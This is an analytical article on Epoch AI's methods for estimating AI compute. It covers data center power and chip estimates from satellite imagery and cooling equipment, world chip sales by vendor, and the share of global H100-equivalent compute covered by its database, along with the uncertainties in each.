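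The Federation of American Scientists reports that in late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that satellite images could do much to track computing power, since it is hard to get chip numbers, chip types or power consumption from them. The Federation replies that images are still valuable for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Both positions look partly right. The Colossus 2 estimates show that chiller counts can give a useful power figure, but the two totals for Wuhu differed by a factor of 1.8 while the power figure barely changed.

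### How accurate the power estimates are

The specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the cooling model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, for example on the fan speed. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, the estimates were nearly exact. In other cases it had a reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that value.

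This range probably makes the model look more accurate than it would be at a new site, because the researchers tuned the model on the same reference data. The largest error was higher before the tuning. A stricter test would use only sites that were not used for tuning. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, so the comparison partly measures how well two methods agree. A reference value exists only if someone has disclosed something about the site, so the test leaves out the most secretive owners.

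Epoch AI also thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 200 megawatts, that means an 80% chance that the true value is between 143 and 280 megawatts.

The factor of 1.4 covers only uncertainty about power, and uncertainty about the chips widens the range further. Suppose an analyst estimates a data center's power at 200 megawatts, with a range of 143 to 280, and does not know whether it contains H100s or GB200s. By the illustrative calculation above, 143 megawatts of H100s would come to 117,000 H100e, and 280 megawatts of GB200s would come to 335,000, nearly three times as much. Analysts rarely know so little, since the owner and opening date usually rule out many chips.

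A disclosed chip count can remove most of this uncertainty. For Colossus 1, Epoch AI's calculations from cooling and other evidence ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts. But Ontiveros and colleagues put the site's chips at roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. An H200 has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so the chips total about 276,000 H100e, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

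### Six estimates for Abilene

Abilene is one of the best-documented sites in the database. Epoch AI has six figures for its facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some are direct reports of capacity and others are outputs of the cooling and chip models. After comparing them, the researchers chose 147 megawatts as the most trustworthy. If they had had only the highest figure, they would have overestimated the power by 29% and put the full site's compute at about 1.3 million H100e instead of 1.0 million.

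Crusoe, the company developing the site, had reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building. In September 2026, Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* points out that this is exactly six times 103. Oracle and Crusoe work on the same project, so their figures may have a common origin. Still, Epoch AI had expected the finished site to have 843 megawatts and had to lower this by only 2%, to 824.

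The opening dates were harder to estimate than the power. In March 2026, the researchers doubted that Buildings 3 and 4 were fully running. On April 22, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI therefore dated the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. In late July, it still had no confirmation that any of the last four buildings were running.

The researchers added Buildings 5 and 6 after Oracle's announcement, assuming that "delivered" meant the chips were installed and ready to use. Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8. The researchers compared Building 8 with an earlier image of Building 3, which had probably needed seven more months at that point, and estimated an opening date of November 1.

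As a result, the database's figure for Abilene doubled in less than a week. Epoch AI raised it from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e on October 28 and to 1,019,000 on November 1. A quarter of the current total comes from two buildings whose opening date is an extrapolation. If they weren't yet running in early December, the estimate of the site's operational compute would be too high by about 255,000 H100e, even if the power and chip estimates were correct. That error would be larger than the total compute of the existing Omaha data center.

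### When the cooling misleads

At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, the cooling model initially gave 1.5 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considered unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water, for evaporative cooling towers.

Fans that cool a closed water loop are easy to mistake for cooling-tower fans because they can be just as wide. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes a closed loop cooled by 172 fans, each 20 feet (about 6 meters) across. They are wider than the fans on Google's cooling towers in Omaha, which each account for about 15 megawatts of cooling. Without evaporation, a fan of similar width removes much less heat.

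Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the finished building at 369 megawatts of IT power and 446,000 H100e, so the first result was about four times too high. The entry draws on images of the construction, company statements, filings and the chips available at the time, and doesn't list the cooling model among its sources. The environmental group Clean Wisconsin lists 450 megawatts for the first phase of Microsoft's project. With a peak PUE of 1.2, 369 megawatts of IT power would mean 443 megawatts for the facility, which is close to the 450 megawatts if the first phase consists of that one building.

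SynMax, a company that sells satellite and drone monitoring, flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site on August 20, 2026. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) lists a capacity of only 114 megawatts for the first facility, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure. The page doesn't explain what this capacity includes, so the figure is weak evidence that Epoch AI is wrong.

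The thermal images are more informative. They showed that some of the cooling equipment was warm and some was close to air temperature, which SynMax interpreted as partial or increasing load. Epoch AI had counted the building as operational since April. The building's H100e would be lower if some chips hadn't yet arrived, but not if they were all installed and only lightly used.

The Fairwater error was easy to notice because the answer was absurd, but a similar mistake at a smaller site might have produced a believable number. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* does use the cooling model for the sister site near Atlanta, but it also draws on drone images, which can help identify the exact type of cooling.

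The cooling model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which cool their chips directly with air and have no obvious fans outside to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* therefore relies on regulatory filings and outside reporting. It estimates 398 megawatts and 300,000 H100e for the first seven buildings in New Carlisle, Indiana. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. The researchers judged that this number was consistent with the seven buildings. It would mean about 800 watts per chip, including the server and network.

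The opening dates of these buildings are also less certain, because there is no cooling equipment to watch. The researchers mainly look at roofs and generators instead. As a rule of thumb, they assume a building starts operating five months after its roof is complete. For two of the newest buildings in New Carlisle, they added four months because equipment around them was unfinished.

Epoch AI expects fewer data centers to use this kind of cooling as chips become more densely packed, but Amazon's sites still account for a good deal of the compute in its database. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, at 284 megawatts and 214,000 H100e. That is about 750 H100e per megawatt, the same as for the first seven buildings in New Carlisle, so the researchers appear to have used the same conversion for both. If that conversion is too high, both estimates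 are too high, and adding them together won't cancel the error.

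## Estimating the total compute delivered worldwide

A list of sites can't give a world total, so Epoch AI starts from the number of chips sold. Thousands of buildings may hold AI chips, but by Epoch AI's estimate, six companies design more than 90% of the world's AI compute. Most of them are publicly listed and report revenue every quarter. A chip counts toward the total wherever it ends up, and even smuggled chips are included because Nvidia recorded the original sale.

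Estimating the world total from sales also keeps the numerator and denominator of the coverage share mostly independent. If Epoch AI derived the total from its listed sites, any error in the site estimates would carry over into the total.

Epoch AI's documentation for the Chip Sales database describes a separate method for estimating sales by each of the six companies: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Few of them disclose how many chips they sell. Epoch AI reports that most of the resulting 90% intervals span about a factor of two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the central estimate.

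### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells more AI compute than any other company. For each of its chip models, Epoch AI calculates:

units = compute revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price

delivered compute = units × H100e per unit

Nvidia divides its data center revenue into compute and networking (the cables and switches that connect chips). Compute makes up 80% to 85% of the total. This share includes a little software and cloud revenue, so Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of it comes from hardware. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish a breakdown by chip model, but its executives often describe the mix when they present quarterly results. For the quarter ending in April 2025, for example, they said that the new Blackwell generation accounted for nearly 70% of compute revenue. Chip prices come from press reports and analysts.

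The H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, makes a convenient example. It first shipped in February 2024, at the start of a Nvidia fiscal year in which compute revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI gives the H20 a revenue share of about 13% and an average 2024 price of about $12,200:

$102.3 billion × 13% ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million chips

H20 chips add roughly 163,000 H100e to the world total, at about 0.15 H100e each. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts put 2024 H20 shipments at around 1 million. Epoch AI's estimate and the analysts' figure aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI's price range also draws on press reports about the H20.

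The split of revenue between chip models matters because newer chips deliver more compute per dollar. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, $1 billion buys about 39,000 H100e of Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) but about 67,000 H100e of GB200s, a Blackwell product. An analyst who assigns too much revenue to the older generation will underestimate total compute, even if the revenue figure is exact.

Prices are harder to determine than revenue. Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue pays for other components. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the GPUs alone. The effect on Nvidia's average revenue per chip is probably much smaller, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. Epoch AI accounts for this by widening its price ranges. For the GB200, it uses $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "a somewhat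 unprincipled widening" of a range of $35,000 to $40,000.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed how many chips of each generation the company had shipped through October, excluding China. His slide gave 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he counted each chip as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the actual number of chips was 3 million. The last row of the table converts the Hopper and Blackwell counts to H100e, at 1 per Hopper chip and 2.5 per Blackwell chip.

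| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Combined H100e | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | −7% |

The model estimates too many Hopper chips and too few Blackwell chips, so it may assign too much revenue to Hopper. That would explain only part of the Blackwell shortfall, because the 300,000 extra Hopper chips represent about $8 billion, enough for around 220,000 GB200s, and the shortfall is 460,000. Nvidia's comments on the split between the generations in 2025 were also fairly specific, which makes this explanation less likely.

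Alternatively, Epoch AI's Blackwell prices may be too high. Dividing the same revenue by a lower price would raise both the chip count and the H100e total. Or Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper, weaker Blackwell variants than the model assumes. In that case, the chip count is too low but the compute estimate is closer to correct, because each missing chip adds less compute. Rounding can't explain the difference, since 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million pieces of silicon, which would round to 5 million rather than 6 million.

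Estimates of Hopper revenue also differ. Huang said that 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each, while Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to them. Rounding or server components may explain some of the difference. Some may also come from the L40, a lower-end data center GPU, because Epoch AI sets its sales to zero and so counts its revenue as Hopper revenue. However, one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, far too little to explain the whole difference.

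A 7% error is small compared with the uncertainty for other vendors. But the check ends in October 2025, and if growth has continued at recent rates, more than half of all compute ever delivered has shipped since then.

### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the detailed design and orders production from TSMC. Neither company publishes how many TPUs Google buys, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom in total and divides it by an estimated price per chip.

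Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives said that custom AI chips made up roughly 65% of this, or $13 billion, and Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of that to Google. For the price, the researchers add up the cost of a chip's silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then allow for Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

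A TPUv7 that costs about $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI's central estimate of the price is $12,000. Two other sources gave $12,000 and $13,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at $12,000.

The mix of TPU generations is even less certain. Google's $12 billion would buy about 1 million TPUv7s, or 2.9 million of the cheaper TPUv6e at $4,100. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with industry experts to estimate how many of each Broadcom produced. A change in the mix can also make total compute grow much faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their compute doubled to 2 million H100e.

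The best evidence for Amazon is a single sentence from February 2026, in which the company said it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed". The word could mean delivered or running, and the count probably dates from early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests that these ambiguities might add an error of 10%. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed, so the chips come to about 930,000 H100e.

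A month earlier, Epoch AI had used satellite images and other evidence about the data centers in New Carlisle and Madison County to estimate 2.5 million Trainium2s, 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Its researchers later formalized this kind of reasoning. They estimated that the two sites held about 1 million chips, then divided by the sites' share of the Trainium2s that Anthropic uses (70% to 85%) and by Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s (60% to 90%). The result is 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval.

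This small trial of estimating a total from sites went badly because the researchers had to guess what fraction of the chips they were seeing. The error had a limited effect on the world total, since the excess of 1.1 million chips equals about 730,000 H100e, less than 4% of the roughly 20 million H100e that the six vendors had delivered by the end of 2025.

AMD combines revenue from AI GPUs and server processors in its financial reports. It disclosed that AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, so the estimate for that year starts from a reported figure. For 2025, Epoch AI had to infer the split from AMD's comments about demand and export controls. For the second quarter, it estimated that AI GPUs made up 25% to 40% of AMD's $3.24 billion in data center revenue, so the high estimate is 60% above the low one before accounting for uncertainty about prices.

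### Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI takes its Huawei figures from other analysts because Huawei doesn't report revenue from its Ascend chips in enough detail. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates about 600,000 of the newer 910C chips and 200,000 of the older 910B. The calculation below uses the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each chip's speed.

| | 910C | 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 600,000 | 200,000 |
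| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 1,500–1,600 trillion | 560–800 trillion |
| H100e per chip | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Compute | about 470,000 H100e | about 69,000 H100e |

The sum is about 540,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own figure is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. It is the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws chip counts and speeds at random from their ranges. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C, so it assumed double the chip's 16-bit speed.

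The interval looks too narrow given how much the analysts disagree. SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs, and Epoch AI mostly follows this projection because SemiAnalysis's work is the most detailed. The research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, or about 390,000 H100e, which is well below the interval. The US Commerce Department gave only 200,000 Ascend chips in total, which would be less than 160,000 H100e even if all of them were 910Cs. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce figure covers only chips made in China without imported parts. Choosing the lowest of these figures would cut the world total by about 2%, but would lower an estimate of China's domestic production by a factor of three.

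The count is much firmer for Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, whose 2025 annual report discloses sales of 117,436 chips. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centers, a number it infers from the revenue of that business. It counts the remaining 110,000 or so as Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. The chip's speed is less clear. Epoch AI uses 0.26 H100e per chip, but doubling a 16-bit figure from a Cambricon presentation would give 0.35. Either way, Cambricon's 2025 sales come to less than 40,000 H100e.

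### What the total leaves out

Some gaps make the world total too low and others make it too high.

| Gap or uncertainty | Effect on the total | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Other chip designers | Too low | Under 10% |
| Chips sold before 2022 (Nvidia), 2023 (Google) or 2024 (others) | Too low | Small |
| Amazon's Trainium3 | Too low in early 2026 | Perhaps 180,000 chips in 2025 |
| Retired chips | Too high | A few percent at most |
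| Unsold inventory | Too high if analysts count production instead of sales | Up to 700,000 H200s in early 2026 |

The figure of under 10% for other designers is Epoch AI's judgment, based partly on limited research into each company and partly on the view that a seller as large as AMD would be hard to miss. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel aimed to sell up to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each with specifications roughly equal to an H100's, but later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, so it probably sold far fewer. Microsoft, Cerebras and Groq have disclosed little about their volumes. Chinese designers other than Huawei and Cambricon are also missing.

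Epoch AI left Trainium3 out when it wrote the Amazon documentation in February 2026, two months after the chip became generally available. The table's figure of 180,000 chips is a Morgan Stanley forecast from a year earlier of production at TSMC, which comes before delivery. The number of Amazon's oldest AI chips is also uncertain, with estimates for 2024 ranging from 200,000 to 1 million, but each has only about 30% of a Trainium2's speed.

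Nvidia's revenue gives a rough upper bound on how much retired chips could reduce its total compute. The fiscal year that ended in January 2023 accounted for only 4% of the company's compute revenue from the start of that year through October 2025, and chips sold then delivered less compute per dollar than later ones. Even if owners had scrapped all of those chips, Nvidia's total would fall by less than 4%, and that share shrinks as sales grow.

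Unsold inventory matters most for estimates that start from factory output. In a separate model of memory chip supply, Epoch AI cites reports implying that about 2 million H200s had been made by early 2026, of which about 700,000 were unsold. Revenue-based estimates automatically exclude unsold chips. Estimates of Huawei's volumes often count chips produced, so they could include chips still in a warehouse.

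### The size of the stock and how fast it grows

When Epoch AI launched the database in January 2026, it put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, excluding the rest of the server and the building. The documentation now gives a total of about 20 million H100e through the end of 2025, including more than 10 million sold that year.

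Growth figures need more care because some measure growth in the total stock of compute and others measure growth in quarterly sales. If vendors sold 4 million H100e every quarter, sales growth would be zero, but a stock of 20 million would grow to 36 million in a year.

The most widely quoted growth rate for the world's AI computing capacity measures growth in sales, not in total capacity. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Luke Emberson wrote that total available computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, but Emberson fitted that trend to the compute sold each quarter. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of that work, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the growth rate.

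A newer paper, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, October 2026), gives a lower estimate: quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. The two results are compatible because the earlier trend includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but according to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recognized no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

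If sales grow 2.5-fold every year for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, and 60% of it is always less than a year old (1 − 1/2.5). For 2025, that would mean sales of 12 million H100e out of the stock of 20 million, which fits Epoch AI's "over 10M". If the trend continued from 2025 sales of 10 to 12 million H100e, vendors would have delivered another 16 to 20 million in the first three quarters of 2026, bringing the stock to roughly 36 to 40 million by the end of September. This extrapolation assumes that sales rose smoothly from quarter to quarter.

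### What H100-equivalents miss

All these totals are based on chips' peak arithmetic speed. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. Chips can serve many users with one pass through the parameters, but memory speed still often limits them before arithmetic speed does.

The H200, for example, counts as 1 H100e because it uses the same processor as the H100, but it has more and faster memory. The think tank IFP describes the H200 as superior for running models, and Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* puts its advantage at up to 1.9 times on one version of Meta's Llama model.

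The H20 shows a larger gap. US export rules limit a chip's total processing performance, which is its operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores 2,368, and dividing by 8 bits gives 296 trillion operations per second, or 0.15 of an H100. Nvidia reduced the arithmetic speed to satisfy the rules but kept memory slightly faster than the H100's, so the H20 serves models far better than 0.15 suggests. Its 2024 price of $12,200, which was 43% of an H100's, also suggests that 0.15 understates its usefulness, but Chinese customers had few legal alternatives, which probably raised what they were willing to pay.

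Counting a million H20s as 150,000 H100e is reasonable for work limited by arithmetic speed, such as much of large-model training, but too low for serving users. At that ratio, the 84,000 H20s at Huawei's Wuhu site contribute only about 12,600 of its 53,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, is an attempt to directly measure chips' capacity for inference, which means running trained models. Jason Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The unit is the GB300, a recent Nvidia Blackwell product, and the modeled workload is AI agents. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on this index, compared with 2.5 times in 8-bit arithmetic.

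A difference that large can reverse a ranking. Suppose one company owns 1 million H100s and another owns 200,000 GB300s. In H100e, the first company has twice as much compute (1 million against 500,000). On the index, the first company's H100s equal only 40,000 GB300s, so the second company has five times as much.

The index also depends on how the owner connects the chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that GB300s in racks of 72 have about 1.9 times the modeled capacity per GPU of B300s in servers of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. An analyst who infers the chip type from a building's age and owner would still need to know the server design.

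How much inference a chip provides depends on how people use it, so no single index can measure it. In results published on November 23, 2026 by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, a Vera Rubin system produced about 48,900 tokens per second while handling 1,536 requests at once. With five requests, the same class of system produced about 800 tokens per second, but each user received text five times as fast. Output also depends on storage and software. In a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius, a server with eight B300s produced 3.7 times as many tokens when it could fetch earlier parts of a conversation from shared storage instead of recomputing them.

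Memory speed alone would also be a poor replacement for H100e. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's chips have no high-bandwidth memory, the separate memory that GPUs and TPUs use. A total based on high-bandwidth memory would count these chips as zero, even though they store data on the processor itself and can move it at 150 terabytes per second, roughly 15 times as fast as an Nvidia B200.

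The coverage share also depends on the measure of compute. Newer chips have improved much more at inference than at arithmetic, and Epoch AI's list leaves out most of the older buildings, where many older chips probably are. Its sites could therefore hold a larger share of the world's inference capacity than their 46% share of the world's H100e.

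## Calculating the covered share and its uncertainty

Dividing the compute at the listed sites by all the AI compute ever delivered makes coverage look too low. Two corrections take out the chips that aren't running yet and those that no longer run:

coverage share = operational compute at listed sites ÷ (compute delivered up to one delay earlier − compute since retired)

The delay is the average time between when a chip is sold and when it starts operating. Epoch AI used a three-month delay to calculate the coverage of its AI Data Centers database for March 31, 2026. The listed sites had 5.2 million H100e in operation. With that delay, the chips running worldwide at the end of March were those sold through the end of 2025, or 20.2 million H100e. Dividing 5.2 million by 20.2 million gives a coverage of 26%.

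Retired chips make little difference to the covered share. Epoch AI believes that a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years. At 2.6-fold annual growth, chips more than three years old make up about 6% of the stock (1 ÷ 2.6³), so even if owners scrapped all of them, December's 46% would rise only to 49%. Chip designers missing from the sales data could lower the share by slightly more. If they account for a tenth of the world's compute and Epoch AI's calculation doesn't already allow for them, the 46% should be about 41%.

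### The effect of the delay

The delay matters much more, because much of the stock is new. If the stock grows g-fold per year, a delay of L years multiplies the coverage share by g^L. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts recent growth in compute at 2.6-fold a year, so each quarter of delay multiplies the share by 1.27 (2.6^0.25).

The table below applies this to the March 2026 figures. It is illustrative because it assumes smooth growth. The last column uses the faster 3.3-fold rate that Emberson found for the years since 2022.

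| Assumed delay | World compute running, at 2.6-fold growth | Coverage share | Share at 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 million H100e | 20% | 19% |
| Three months | 20.2 million H100e | 26% | 26% |
| Six months | 15.9 million H100e | 33% | 35% |

The published 26% already includes one quarter of delay, and a second quarter would raise it to 33%. Shipment figures for the last quarter of 2025 give the same result. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists 2.96 million H100e from Nvidia, which is 65.5% of the total for the companies included, so that total is about 4.5 million. Subtracting that from 20.2 million leaves 15.7 million, of which 5.2 million is 33%. Voronoi uses the same measure as Epoch AI and probably the same data, so the match confirms the assumption of smooth growth but not the sales figures.

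The average delay matters far more than the spread around it. If half the chips took one month and half took five, the estimate of running compute would differ by only about 1% from the estimate if every chip took three. But if the average is really six months, the listed sites' share of running compute is considerably higher than the published figure.

### From 15% to 46%

Epoch AI has published several coverage figures since it launched the database.

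| Date | Sites listed | Compute at sites | World total | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | 13 | 2.5 million H100e | about 15 million H100e | about 15% |
| March 31, 2026 | – | 5.2 million H100e | 20.2 million H100e | 26% |
| September 16, 2026 | 86 | – | – | 44% |
| December 3, 2026 | 99 (end of November) | – | – | 46% |

The first figure differs slightly from the 17% its inputs give (2.5 divided by 15), probably because of rounding. Epoch AI also compared the 13 sites with all chips delivered by then and mentioned no delay, so the November and March figures are not strictly comparable.

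The share can rise because Epoch AI adds sites to the list or because the listed sites grow faster than the world total. An analyst can separate the two by following a fixed list of sites over time. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a dated history of 56 sites, including forecasts for the rest of the year. The table adds up these sites' running compute on three dates and divides each sum by a world total that includes a three-month delay and grows 2.6-fold a year, so the shares are illustrative.

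| | November 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World compute running | 13.7 million H100e | 20.2 million H100e | 31.3 million H100e |
| Compute at the 56 sites | 3.1 million H100e | 4.9 million H100e | 9.8 million H100e (forecast) |
| Share at the 56 sites | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Published share | about 15% | 26% | 44% |

Between November and March, the 56 sites grew about as fast as the world total, so nearly all of the rise in the published share came from the longer list and the change in method. From March to September, the 56 sites' share rose by about 7 percentage points, while the published share rose by 18.

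With the three-month delay, the original 13 sites would have accounted for 18% in November 2025. September's 44% is 26 points higher. Growth at the 56 sites explains about 8 of those points, and additions to the list and revised estimates explain the other 18, or roughly two-thirds of the rise. Even the 8 points partly reflect how Epoch AI chose the sites. Many of the 56 were still under construction in late 2025, so as a group they were bound to grow quickly.

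A figure from the summer makes the rise in coverage look more sudden than it was. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that in July the database covered roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, with about 12 million H100e at more than 60 sites. Those numbers imply a world total of 44 million H100e, which is too high for July. The 12 million probably includes buildings still under construction, since Liang counted such sites. The 27% was probably out of date, because the 56 sites alone should have reached about 35% by mid-July. According to Epoch AI, the database had 75 sites on August 4, and the 11 sites added by mid-September can hardly have raised coverage from 27% to 44%.

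For the share to rise from 44% to 46%, the total compute of the listed sites had to grow faster than the world total, which would have grown by about 23% in those eleven weeks. Much of that growth can come from sites already on the list. Between November 27 and November 30, the database went from 96 sites and 15.1 gigawatts of IT power to 99 sites and 15.7 gigawatts. Two existing sites, Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus, added 300 megawatts and at least 200 megawatts respectively, so the three new sites can't have contributed much.

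### Why the interval is so wide

The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, 79%, is 2.6 times the lower end, 30%. For a quantity whose errors multiply, the natural measure of uncertainty is the standard deviation of its logarithm. If the logarithm follows a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide:

log standard deviation = ln(79 ÷ 30) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.29

A typical error would therefore multiply or divide the share by about 1.3. Epoch AI details its calculation in a notebook. Its written methodology doesn't break the interval down by source of error, so the breakdown that follows is an inference from the published figures.

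If errors at individual sites are independent, they can't explain the width. Epoch AI expects 80% of its compute estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth for record-setting sites and 1.5 for the others. A factor of 1.5 corresponds to a log standard deviation of 0.32 (ln 1.5 ÷ 1.28). Across many sites, overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. For 99 sites of equal size, the sum would have a log standard deviation of just 0.03 (0.32 ÷ √99).

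The five largest sites hold roughly 30% of the listed compute, so less of the error cancels out than if all sites were the same size. Allowing for this raises the figure to between 0.05 and 0.08. If nothing else were uncertain, the 90% interval for the covered share would run from about 40% to 52% at the widest.

The rest must come from errors that affect many sites at once, or from the world total and the delay. If Epoch AI's standard allowance for networking and storage is too low, and a typical site has 10% fewer chips than the formula gives, the sum will be about a tenth too high, however many sites the list contains. The cooling model and the assumptions about which chips a company installs can cause the same kind of error.

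A rough reconstruction of the December figure shows how much the chip assumptions matter. At the end of November, the five largest sites had 4.85 million H100e and 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, or about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If the other 94 sites had the same ratio, the whole list would total 17.2 million H100e. If they had only 840 H100e per megawatt, like Google's Omaha data center, it would total 14.3 million. If the world total grew 2.6-fold a year from 20.2 million at the end of 2025, about 38 million H100e would have been delivered by early September, one quarter before the coverage estimate. The share would be 45% in the first case and 37% in the second, even though the sites and their power are the same.

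The table shows one combination of errors that would produce the published width. The 90% factors for the world total and the delay are assumptions, and the last row is whatever remains. If the four sources of error are independent, their contributions to the variance (the squared log standard deviations) sum to the total.

| Source of error | 90% of outcomes within a factor of | Log standard deviation | Share of variance |
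|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors at sites | 1.14 | 0.08 | 7% |
| World total of delivered compute | 1.2 | 0.11 | 14% |
| Delay (three months, give or take three) | 1.27 | 0.15 | 24% |
| Shared errors at sites | 1.43 | 0.22 | 54% |

If the world total were as uncertain as most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips (a factor of about 1.5 in either direction), it would account for most of the interval by itself. The total is probably less uncertain than that, because errors for different vendors partly cancel and the model for Nvidia, the largest vendor, came within 7% of the company's own count. Whichever combination of uncertainties is assumed, the independent site errors account for less than a tenth of the variance. Adding another hundred sites could therefore raise the covered share, but it would hardly narrow the interval in proportional terms. Disclosed chip counts at a range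 of sites would help more, because they would show whether the standard assumptions are systematically too high or too low.

It also looks hard for a single error to produce either end of the interval, though several moderate errors in the same direction could. If the world total is right, a share of 79% would require the listed sites to have about 30 million H100e, or 1,900 per megawatt. Abilene has the highest ratio of the five largest sites, at about 1,240. If the site estimates are right instead, a 79% share would mean that only about 22 million H100e were running worldwide, barely more than vendors had delivered by the end of 2025. A share of 30% would require either a world total of nearly 60 million H100e or an average of about 730 per megawatt across the listed sites, which is less than at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

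Some errors partly cancel in the covered share because Epoch AI uses chip sales both to estimate the world total and to guess which chips a site holds. If its sales model overestimates the proportion of the newest chips, both the site estimates and the world total will be too high, and their ratio will change less than either one. An error in the cooling model affects only the site estimates, so it affects the covered share in full.

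### Checking coverage by chip model

An analyst can also calculate coverage separately for each chip:

coverage of a chip model = chips of that model at listed sites ÷ chips of that model sold

This avoids converting different chips to H100e. For a chip model no longer on sale, the delay also stops mattering, because nearly all the chips that will ever run are already installed, but retirements matter more.

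Epoch AI calculated these shares for its older GPU Clusters database as of early 2025:

| Chip | Share of chips covered |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300X | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 12% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia chips designed for China (A800, H800, H20) | about 2% |

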